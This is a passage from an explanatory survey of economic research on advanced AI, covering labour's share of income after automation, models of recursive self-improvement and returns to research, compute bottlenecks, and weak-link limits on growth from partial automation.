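where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing it would take to replace the people whose hardest work machines also do, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. N is the contribution of people whose hardest work is supplementary and left to humans. It is always worth less than the computing that could replace them, because otherwise firms would automate their work too. Before AGI, people and computers need each other. Afterwards their contributions simply add up.

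A worker earns the value of the computing needed to do the same work, or less if the work is supplementary. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten units of computing can replace each of them, so their work is worth 1,000 units in total. With 1,000 units of machine computing, workers earn half of all income. With 9,000 they earn 10%, and with 99,000 they earn 1%. The wage stays the same, but the labour share tends to zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

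The paper's title comes from this arithmetic. In the last case, output would fall by 0.5% if half the workers quit and by 99% if the machines stopped.

Today's computers have far less computing capacity than human brains. Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, the bottom of the range he uses, eight billion people have about 8,000 times as much. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. At that pace, computers would catch up in about 11 years, or 19 years if each brain performs 10^18 operations per second. These comparisons cover only hardware, and they mean little unless AI software becomes as efficient as the brain.

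Restrepo finds that output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, or at some multiple of that rate if machines also do research, but does not explode to infinity. This differs from the result of Farboodi and colleagues mainly because Restrepo takes the path of computing power as given, while in their model people buy machines out of rising output. If people in Restrepo's economy bought computing the same way, growth would again be sA − d, and whether it was explosive would depend on the price of chips.

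### Why wages need not fall

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, left to found a colony without AI, it could produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. If these workers earned less than that in the AI economy, their departure would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output, so these workers must be earning at least as much as before.

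The argument assumes that the colonists need only their own labour. Real colonists would also need land and other resources, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but argues that the total of wages and income from land would still not fall. Wages alone could fall, however, which would leave workers who own no land worse off. In the last row of Trammell and Korinek's table, where machines are perfect replacements for workers and land is scarce, wages fall to zero.

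Wages can also fall without a shortage of land. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one where people work with equipment. When robots improve, investors move money into the robot sector and people are left with less equipment, which makes them less productive. If capital earns a third of income in the human sector, wages rise only when technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

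Total wages also don't show what happens to individual workers. In Restrepo's model, this depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a job only when it becomes worthwhile, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, jobs disappear as soon as someone writes it. For example, suppose an electrician plans circuits and pulls cable. When software takes over the planning, she can spend all her time pulling cable, and her wage may rise because nobody else can do that work. Once a robot can pull cable too, she has no other task to move to, and her wage drops at once to the cost of running the robot.

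### If physical work takes longer

Restrepo's results describe the long run, which could be far off if robots are slow to arrive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the old observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, take machines far more computing than logic does. In Bara's example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and physical work needs ten million times as much computing per hour. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92 years. Between those dates, labour earns half of all income.

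Bara's dates are not forecasts. He assumes that computing power grows by 22% a year, and if it doubled every ten months instead, the 92 years would shrink to 22. His economy also has only about half a million full-time workers, and more workers would take longer to replace. The cost of automation already differs from job to job in Restrepo's model, so Bara is wrong to claim that he relaxes an assumption that all jobs cost the same to automate. He does add the possibility that some essential physical work is impossible to automate, or that computing power stops growing. In either case, labour could keep a share of income forever.

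Even if automation is eventually complete, it could happen too slowly to cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the better objections to their view. If full automation multiplied output by 10,000 but took 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year. They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. Growth would then average 26% to 36% a year, a range that includes the threshold for explosive growth. They add that growth would be uneven, because the last tasks to be automated limit the output of all the others, so automating them adds the most output.

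### A taste for human services

Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Korinek suggests that childcare, sport and religious services could also stay human for this reason.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, tests whether such tastes could keep the labour share high. He starts with an example in which they do. People get up to 10 units of satisfaction from things machines make, following the formula 10(1 − e^(−K)), and up to 1 unit from human services, 1 − e^(−L). Human services are pleasant but never very important. If their supply stays at one unit while machine-made goods increase, labour's share of spending changes as follows:

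| Quantity of machine-made goods, K | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, more of them are worth almost nothing, and a concert ticket costs more than another warehouse full of gadgets. Standard models leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into a single quantity, "output".

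If the labour share were preserved in this way, consumption would grow slowly. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. At K = 10, people spend just 1% of their money on machine-made goods, so even if those goods increased by 45% a year, they would add only about half a percentage point to consumption growth.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented goods will stay scarce, as human services will, and people could spend their money on any of these instead. Mining already makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Some machine-made goods also keep their value however many there are, because buyers want to have more than their rivals, as is the case for many things that armies and marketing departments buy. And some people may always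 want more capital, such as a philanthropist who can always pay for more good works or anyone who can buy extra years of life.

Customers' limited time may be an even bigger problem for human services. People who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on something else, and machine-made entertainment could become so good that many would turn down a free ticket, even if they still valued seeing a human perform. Trammell points out that some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

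He describes the case as a collection of arguments of varying rigour, which seems fair, since nobody has measured how quickly people would tire of goods that do not exist yet. His opening example at least shows that labour's share of income need not fall to zero even if machines can do all the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask instead whether a preference for human work could prevent explosive growth, and think this very unlikely. They suppose that customers insist on people for a quarter of all tasks and that goods made without people are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of one-third. Automating everything else would still multiply output by eight. They say this would count as explosive growth if it took less than a decade, but an eightfold increase over ten years averages only 23% a year. It would have to take less than eight years to qualify. With what they consider more realistic numbers,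 where customers insist on people for 5% to 10% of tasks and substitution is easier, output would rise at least a thousandfold, which could sustain explosive growth for decades.

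## Growth when machines do the research

An economy that builds its own workers can grow quickly without new ideas. Superintelligence would add another feedback loop, because AI that is better at research could improve AI itself, along with chips, medicines, factories and other inventions. That loop might speed up until growth was explosive, or it might slow down. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

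### Self-improvement as an equation

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, running on a fixed number of computers. If S is the quality of the software, a simple equation for its progress is

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

The growth rate is S^(−b), where b measures the drag on progress. As the software improves, growth slows if b is positive, stays steady if b is zero and is hyperbolic if b is negative. Roodman fitted the same kind of equation to world output, but with the sign of b reversed.

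In the table, S starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate in every row.

| b | S after 1 year | S after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 4 | Infinite after 2 years |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines designing better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. If b is 0.5, machines could keep designing better machines forever, but each improvement would take longer than the last.

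The value of b depends on how fast the researchers improve compared with how fast the problems get harder. When software becomes 1% better, the AI systems doing the research get 1% more done. But they have already found the easy improvements, so keeping up the same growth rate takes more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

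If software that is 1% better needs bS% more research to keep improving at the same rate, then b = bS − 1, and software research accelerates on its own only if bS is below 1. This means that doubling research effort must eventually more than double the quality of the software. The return to research is 1/bS, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

### How much harder ideas have become

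In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found diminishing returns to research across the industries, products and firms they studied. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth has continued, they explain, because research effort has risen fast enough to make up for its falling productivity. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes an estimate that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

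Chips are one of the most encouraging cases for self-improvement, despite the 18-fold increase in researchers. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times in four decades, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of density, which makes the equivalent of bS for hardware about 0.2.

For the whole economy, data from Bloom and colleagues imply a return of only 0.32, which is the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used. The equivalent of bS is then about 3.1.

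This estimate assumes that more research effort speeds up progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, agree that the estimate is reliable if that assumption holds, but they find no support for it in the original paper or its data. Research effort has climbed for decades while growth has stayed roughly steady. That could be because ideas are getting harder to find, or because the extra researchers made no difference. Most people will find the second explanation hard to believe, but they need reasons from outside the data to reject it.

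The figures also describe human researchers, and some of the difficulty may be specific to people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, discusses the "burden of knowledge", which means that one person can master a shrinking share of knowledge as it accumulates. An AI system that has read the literature in every field might not have this problem, so the returns to its research could be better than the historical ones, although nobody has measured by how much.

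### Research that still needs people

Aghion, Jones and Jones model research as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. If the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution below one, growth explodes only if machines do all of them, because otherwise the scarce human work limits total research output. If the elasticity is exactly one, growth explodes once machines do a large enough share of the tasks.

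In Tadepalli's model, if machines do a share α of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, even unlimited machine work can multiply research output by no more than (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Share of research tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, a superintelligence limited to half the tasks would speed up research less than sixfold. Automating another 40% of tasks would speed it up far more than improving the machines' performance on the first half.

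Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion from research budgets. In his model, making AI 1% better at the tasks it already does speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to machines. If that share is a tenth, progress speeds up by 0.1%. As AI gets better at those tasks, the share falls, so each further improvement speeds up progress by less. The share rises again when AI takes over new tasks.

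### Software, hardware and everything else

AI software is only one field of research, and progress in one field helps others. Better chips can run more copies of the same AI researcher, and those copies can work on software, the next chips, or batteries. Davidson and colleagues model these spillovers as a network of three kinds of research (software, hardware and general technology), with an investment loop in which higher output pays for more research.

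AI's useful computing power depends on how good the software is, how good the chips are and how many chips there are. To trace the effects once around the network, suppose this computing power rises by 1%.

- AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, so research effort there rises by fS%, and software eventually improves by fS/bS%.
- In the same way, chips improve by fH/bH%.
- General technology improves by fA/bA%. Output rises by more than that, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. Dividing by the labour share, 1 − a, allows for this.
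- AI does a share fY of the work in producing goods and services, which adds fY% to output directly. The extra output from both sources buys more chips.

If these effects add up to more than 1%, the next trip starts with a bigger push than the last one, and growth accelerates. The condition is

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − a)·bA) > 1

If AI does the same share f of the work everywhere, and bS is 1, bH is 0.2, bA is 3.1 and the labour share is 0.6, then the left side is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 7.5f. It passes 1 when f is about 13%.

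| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed for growth to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Production and all three kinds of research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | More than 100% |
| Production only | More than 100% |
| General research only | More than 100% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low because hardware contributes 5 of the 7.5 in the sum, reflecting how productive chip research has been in the past. If chip research were only as productive as software research, with bH at 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%. Chip designers would also have to keep finding improvements as the number of researchers grew far beyond what the industry has ever employed, and physical limits might stop them.

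The simpler models help explain the last three rows. Fully automating production alone brings the sum to exactly 1, which is the Y = AK economy with its steady growth. Automating software research alone also brings it to exactly 1 at these values. Fully automating general research brings it to only 0.54, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much faster in general research than in chip research.

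General research could still bring about explosive growth without meeting the condition. If AI did all general research and people still worked in production, research effort growing steadily by 63% a year would eventually produce output growth of 30% a year at the values above. The computing power of Nvidia's chips is growing faster than 63% a year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. If computing power kept growing that quickly for other reasons, explosive growth would not require research to speed itself up, but AI would have to do every research task, including the laboratory work.

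Each share f in the condition is the percentage by which research effort rises when computing power rises by 1%, not the share of code that AI writes or the share of researchers who use it. The formula holds each f constant, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With a lower elasticity, each f would fall as AI labour became abundant, and growth could start to accelerate and then stop accelerating. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

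### From a threshold to a date

Crossing the threshold does not determine when growth would become explosive or how fast it would be. By the same formula as for world output, an economy past the threshold is more than 3,000 years from infinity if b is −0.01 and growth starts at 3% a year, but only two years from it if b is −0.5 and growth starts at 100%.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the timing with a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In the condition above, these shares give a value of about 1.33. Full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 of this, so without the 5% automation in the other sectors, growth would be fast but would not accelerate.

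The six years begin once software research is fully automated, and the simulation does not predict when that will happen. The recent trends it starts from are also exceptional, since AI companies have been increasing their staff and computing power at rates they can't keep up forever. In hyperbolic growth, most of the increase in output comes just before the end, where the equation is least believable. The six-year figure is best read as showing that the loop could be quick if the returns to research hold up.

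### Whether software research pays for itself

The most important of those returns is 1/bS, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli compares published estimates with his own, the only one based mainly on the cost of running language models.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
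| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, another estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | not given | 1–4 |

Software can accelerate on its own only if the return is above 1, and most of the ranges include values above and below 1. With 5% automation elsewhere, as in the six-year simulation, a return of about 0.67 would be enough. Every central estimate is above 0.67, but several ranges extend below it. The evidence therefore favours acceleration in that scenario, but with a lot of uncertainty.

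Tadepalli thinks a single number can't fully describe software quality, because it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does per computer on the tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

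Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research still can't go faster than people can do the rest. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding any AI researchers.

Capability is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software.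 These figures give a capability return of about 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

His estimate of the efficiency return is barely high enough for software research to accelerate. AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of growth rates of 1.07. When he varies all the inputs at random across their plausible ranges, software research accelerates in 49% of 200,000 trials. He warns that this percentage is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Software research accelerates in none of the fifth of trials with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

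The capability figure seems less reliable than it sounds. METR's tasks test software and research skill, and jobs in a real laboratory may have a quite different distribution of lengths. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty, since some decisions that take an experienced researcher ten minutes depend on judgement that AI lacks.

The efficiency return could easily be below 1. Tadepalli counts only people as research input. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computers used for experiments, and by their figure, total research input has tripled each year. Using that figure in Tadepalli's calculation would lower the return from 1.07 to 0.84.

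### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments, and 10% on final training runs. If AI increased the number of researchers a hundredfold while the number of computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

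How much that would hurt depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If the formula used earlier for capital and labour applies here, a hundred times as many researchers would not quite double research output with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but would increase it about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. Tadepalli reports that estimates of this elasticity range from no substitution at all to easy substitution. His own simulations leave the problem out because he considers only the computing that runs AI researchers.

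Much of the disagreement is about how large the experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, smarter AI could waste fewer experiments by choosing better ones. If an idea has to work in a model near the size of the largest ones before anyone can trust it, experiments get more expensive as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear which is true. They suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, or ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of each.

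Better algorithms may also add little capability without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Many of the improvements seem to help only at large scale. Researchers usually assume instead that AI's capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training, so that doubling either one doubles capability.

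They describe an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T stays at 10, better algorithms can raise capability only to 100, so a software explosion would stall until more chips were available. Data could impose a similar limit if, as one AI researcher they cite believes, much of the apparent improvement in algorithms has come from better training data.

Davidson and colleagues include the loop from output back to research because investment can relieve a shortage of computing power. This loop is slower than the one inside a laboratory because companies need factories, power stations and construction crews to get more chips. How fast it could run depends on robot production.

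### The strength of the loop in 2026

To try to measure whether AI research is already speeding itself up, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They get about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. The third is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI gains one point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% a point.

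Direct evidence on the 15% is scarce, so they compare two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would require a gain of more than ninefold.

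Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's own impressions, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% a point. On these numbers, the loop is well short of sustaining itself.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. Estimates of progress in AI software range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, so the fourfold gain would be enough but the METR survey's figures would still be too low. If research inputs have instead grown more than threefold, the threshold would be higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share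 of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may be larger than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at making research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the results suggest that the loop is getting stronger.

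This calculation covers only the loop inside AI laboratories. It leaves out the loops through investment, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. Together with hardware research, those loops make the thresholds of Davidson and colleagues so low. A laboratory could therefore fall short on its own while the wider economy was close to accelerating. Testing that would require knowing what share of the work AI does in chip research and in general research, measured by its effect on output, and nobody has good figures for either.

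Even a self-sustaining loop might not last. Suppose an AI system needs two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI research can improve only one of them. Making that one almost free would nearly halve the total cost, but progress would then stall until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

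Even during a longer acceleration, the rest of the economy could grow much more slowly than AI improves. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and these skills also improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one in the broader abilities that most jobs need. AI could then find better ways to train AI every week while improving slowly at work such as running a hospital ward, which would matter much more for GDP.

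## How tasks that resist automation slow growth

If AI improves quickly at programming but slowly at running a hospital ward, its effect on GDP depends on how much the tasks where it improves slowly hold back the rest. Economists call an essential task that limits total output a weak link, or a bottleneck. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that the accident partly inspired Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, in which one bad step can ruin the work that went into all the others.

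### Ten tasks, nine of them automated

Suppose production takes ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output is then

output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where each x is the amount of one task that gets done. At first every x is 1, so output is 1. Now let machines do nine of the tasks without limit. Nine of the fractions shrink to zero, the tenth is still 1, and output rises to 10.

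That is the result if the workers from the nine automated tasks stay where they are, with nothing useful to do. If they all move to the tenth task, ten times as much of it gets done, the last fraction falls to 1/10, and output rises to 100. The table shows the steps in between.

| Machine output in the nine tasks, compared with what people produced | Output if workers stay | Spending on the tenth task | Output if workers move | Spending on the tenth task |
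|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 53% | 10 | 10% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 92% | 53 | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 99% | 92 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

Improving the machines from 100 times to 1,000 times the human level adds only 8% to output if workers don't move between tasks. Meanwhile, the one task that machines can't do takes up nearly all spending. This is Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol's best-known example was a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts get more expensive compared with goods that factories make ever more cheaply. For the same reason, farming has shrunk to a small part of GDP in rich countries while services have grown.

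The example limits how much richer automation can make people, but not how quickly this happens. A hundredfold increase in output would count as explosive growth if it took less than about 17 years, and a tenfold increase would if it took less than nine. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people got better at the tenth task, unless machines learned to do it.

### What unlimited software would be worth

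Real tasks are not equally important, but what people spend on a task shows how much it matters at present. If a share s of GDP goes on tasks that machines suddenly do without limit, and everyone else stays in place, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this calculation to introduce their study of weak links. Their preferred elasticity is 0.3, which would make the gain less than 1%.

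| Share of GDP automated without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The software figure is less surprising than it looks because it covers only the uses that software already has. A program that takes over an accountant's job automates accounting, which belongs in a lower row of the table. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work. They assume that such work receives half of all pay, or about a third of GDP, and get a gain of 18%, though the formula gives closer to 19%. Conversable Economist also reports a gain of 19%, from the published version of Jones's essay, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. That would fit an elasticity of 0.2.

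These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers do nothing. If all the office workers took up physical work and were as good at it as existing workers, the labour available for it would double. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no extra capital, output would then rise by about 48%. The real gain would presumably lie in between, since a tax lawyer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

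This argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being well below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, which includes firms giving machines more tasks to do. The elasticity between tasks excludes that kind of replacement, so it should be lower.

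They also point to computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect a fall if computing were a poor substitute for everything else, but this one is surprisingly small. If computing became a thousand times cheaper over those years and people had found no new uses for it, an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 would have cut its share to a few hundredths of one per cent. New uses made up nearly all of the difference, so the same data are evidence both for weak links and for how far automation can spread into the tasks around them.

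### Machines and workers since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either a machine or a person can do any task, and a firm picks whichever is cheaper. Automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because the firm switches to the machine when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, while the worker it replaced would hardly have improved.

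Their starting point is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and extra hours of work don't explain. They split it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline includes workers getting better at their tasks and every other source of growth except automation. Separating it from the growth due to automation requires knowing how many tasks machines have taken over, which no statistical office counts.

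ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do and which already existed decades ago. In response to a second prompt, it estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

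Labour productivity, as the formula defines it, grew by 2.3% a year. But when workers concentrate on fewer tasks, more of each remaining task gets done. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect should have raised labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year, implying that people did not get better at the tasks they do. Since total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Over 73 years, that compounds to a roughly fourteenfold gain relative to workers.

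| Sector | Human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over workers, points per year | The same, if ChatGPT's automation rate is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 |

The last column is worrying because if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead in private business almost disappears, and in software it turns negative. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in a disclaimer in their January 2026 draft they call it the key weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not show whether ChatGPT is right about how American firms operated in 1957.

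Their other assumption, that the lead is a minimum, seems safer. They base this on the claim that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. This fits the pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines.

They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss would be at least 57%. A summary of their February seminar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past growth to automation, which is closer to the March draft's results for car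 making, retail and software when automation is frozen in 1987.

If this account is right, past growth came mostly from giving machines more tasks rather than making them better at the tasks they already had. This favours neither side in the argument about AI, because it explains why a machine that excels at a few tasks can leave GDP almost unchanged, but also suggests that one able to do a very wide range of tasks would have a large effect.

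### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti turn their accounting into a growth model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They call this a flywheel. They assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, that 20% of output goes into new capital, and that workers improve by 0.5% a year, a number they chose "via introspection".

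They run the model for two cases. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points. Jones calls these cases "Continuing the Past" and "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026. The slides give the following figures for the central path, except that the dates in the first three rows are those that fit the growth rates.

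| Scenario and date | Growth rate | Income per person, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the past, about 2050 | 2.3% | 4% higher |
| Continuing the past, about 2075 | 2.6% | 15% higher |
| Continuing the past, about 2100 | 3.0% | 38% higher |
| Moore's law everywhere, 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| Moore's law everywhere, 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| Moore's law everywhere, about 2050 | not given | 23.5 times |

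The projections have changed with each version. In the January draft's slow scenario, income was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March draft lowered the 2060 figure to 13%, although its own growth rates would not produce that gain until about 2075. The fast scenario has become faster, with growth in 2040 now at 13%, up from just under 10% in the March draft.

Even in the fast scenario, income would have to grow by about 24% a year on average to get from 3.2 to 23.5 times the old trend within a decade, so growth would probably not pass the 30% threshold until the late 2040s. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

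Another problem with the fast scenario is that it starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, which would put growth at around 6% today. The US economy has grown far more slowly than that. A reader who finds the scenario plausible should probably shift all its dates later.

### Why the end of the story does not show at the beginning

For each speed, the March draft has three versions of the distant future. In one, 3% of tasks can never be automated, so growth eventually drops towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In another, machines take over every task by a finite date and output goes to infinity. In the central version, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

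At the historical speed, growth rises slowly from 2% to about 3% over 75 years on all three paths. Even in 2090, it would be impossible to tell from the national accounts whether the economy was heading for infinite output or stagnation. Until then, people still do enough essential work to hold output back, so it makes little difference whether machines will eventually take over the rest.

This is the most useful result in the paper because it holds for a range of possible futures. It also means that decades of ordinary growth would be poor evidence against explosive growth later, at least if automation continued at its old pace.

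Whether growth explodes on the central path depends on the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti sum up in one number. It is roughly

(0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%

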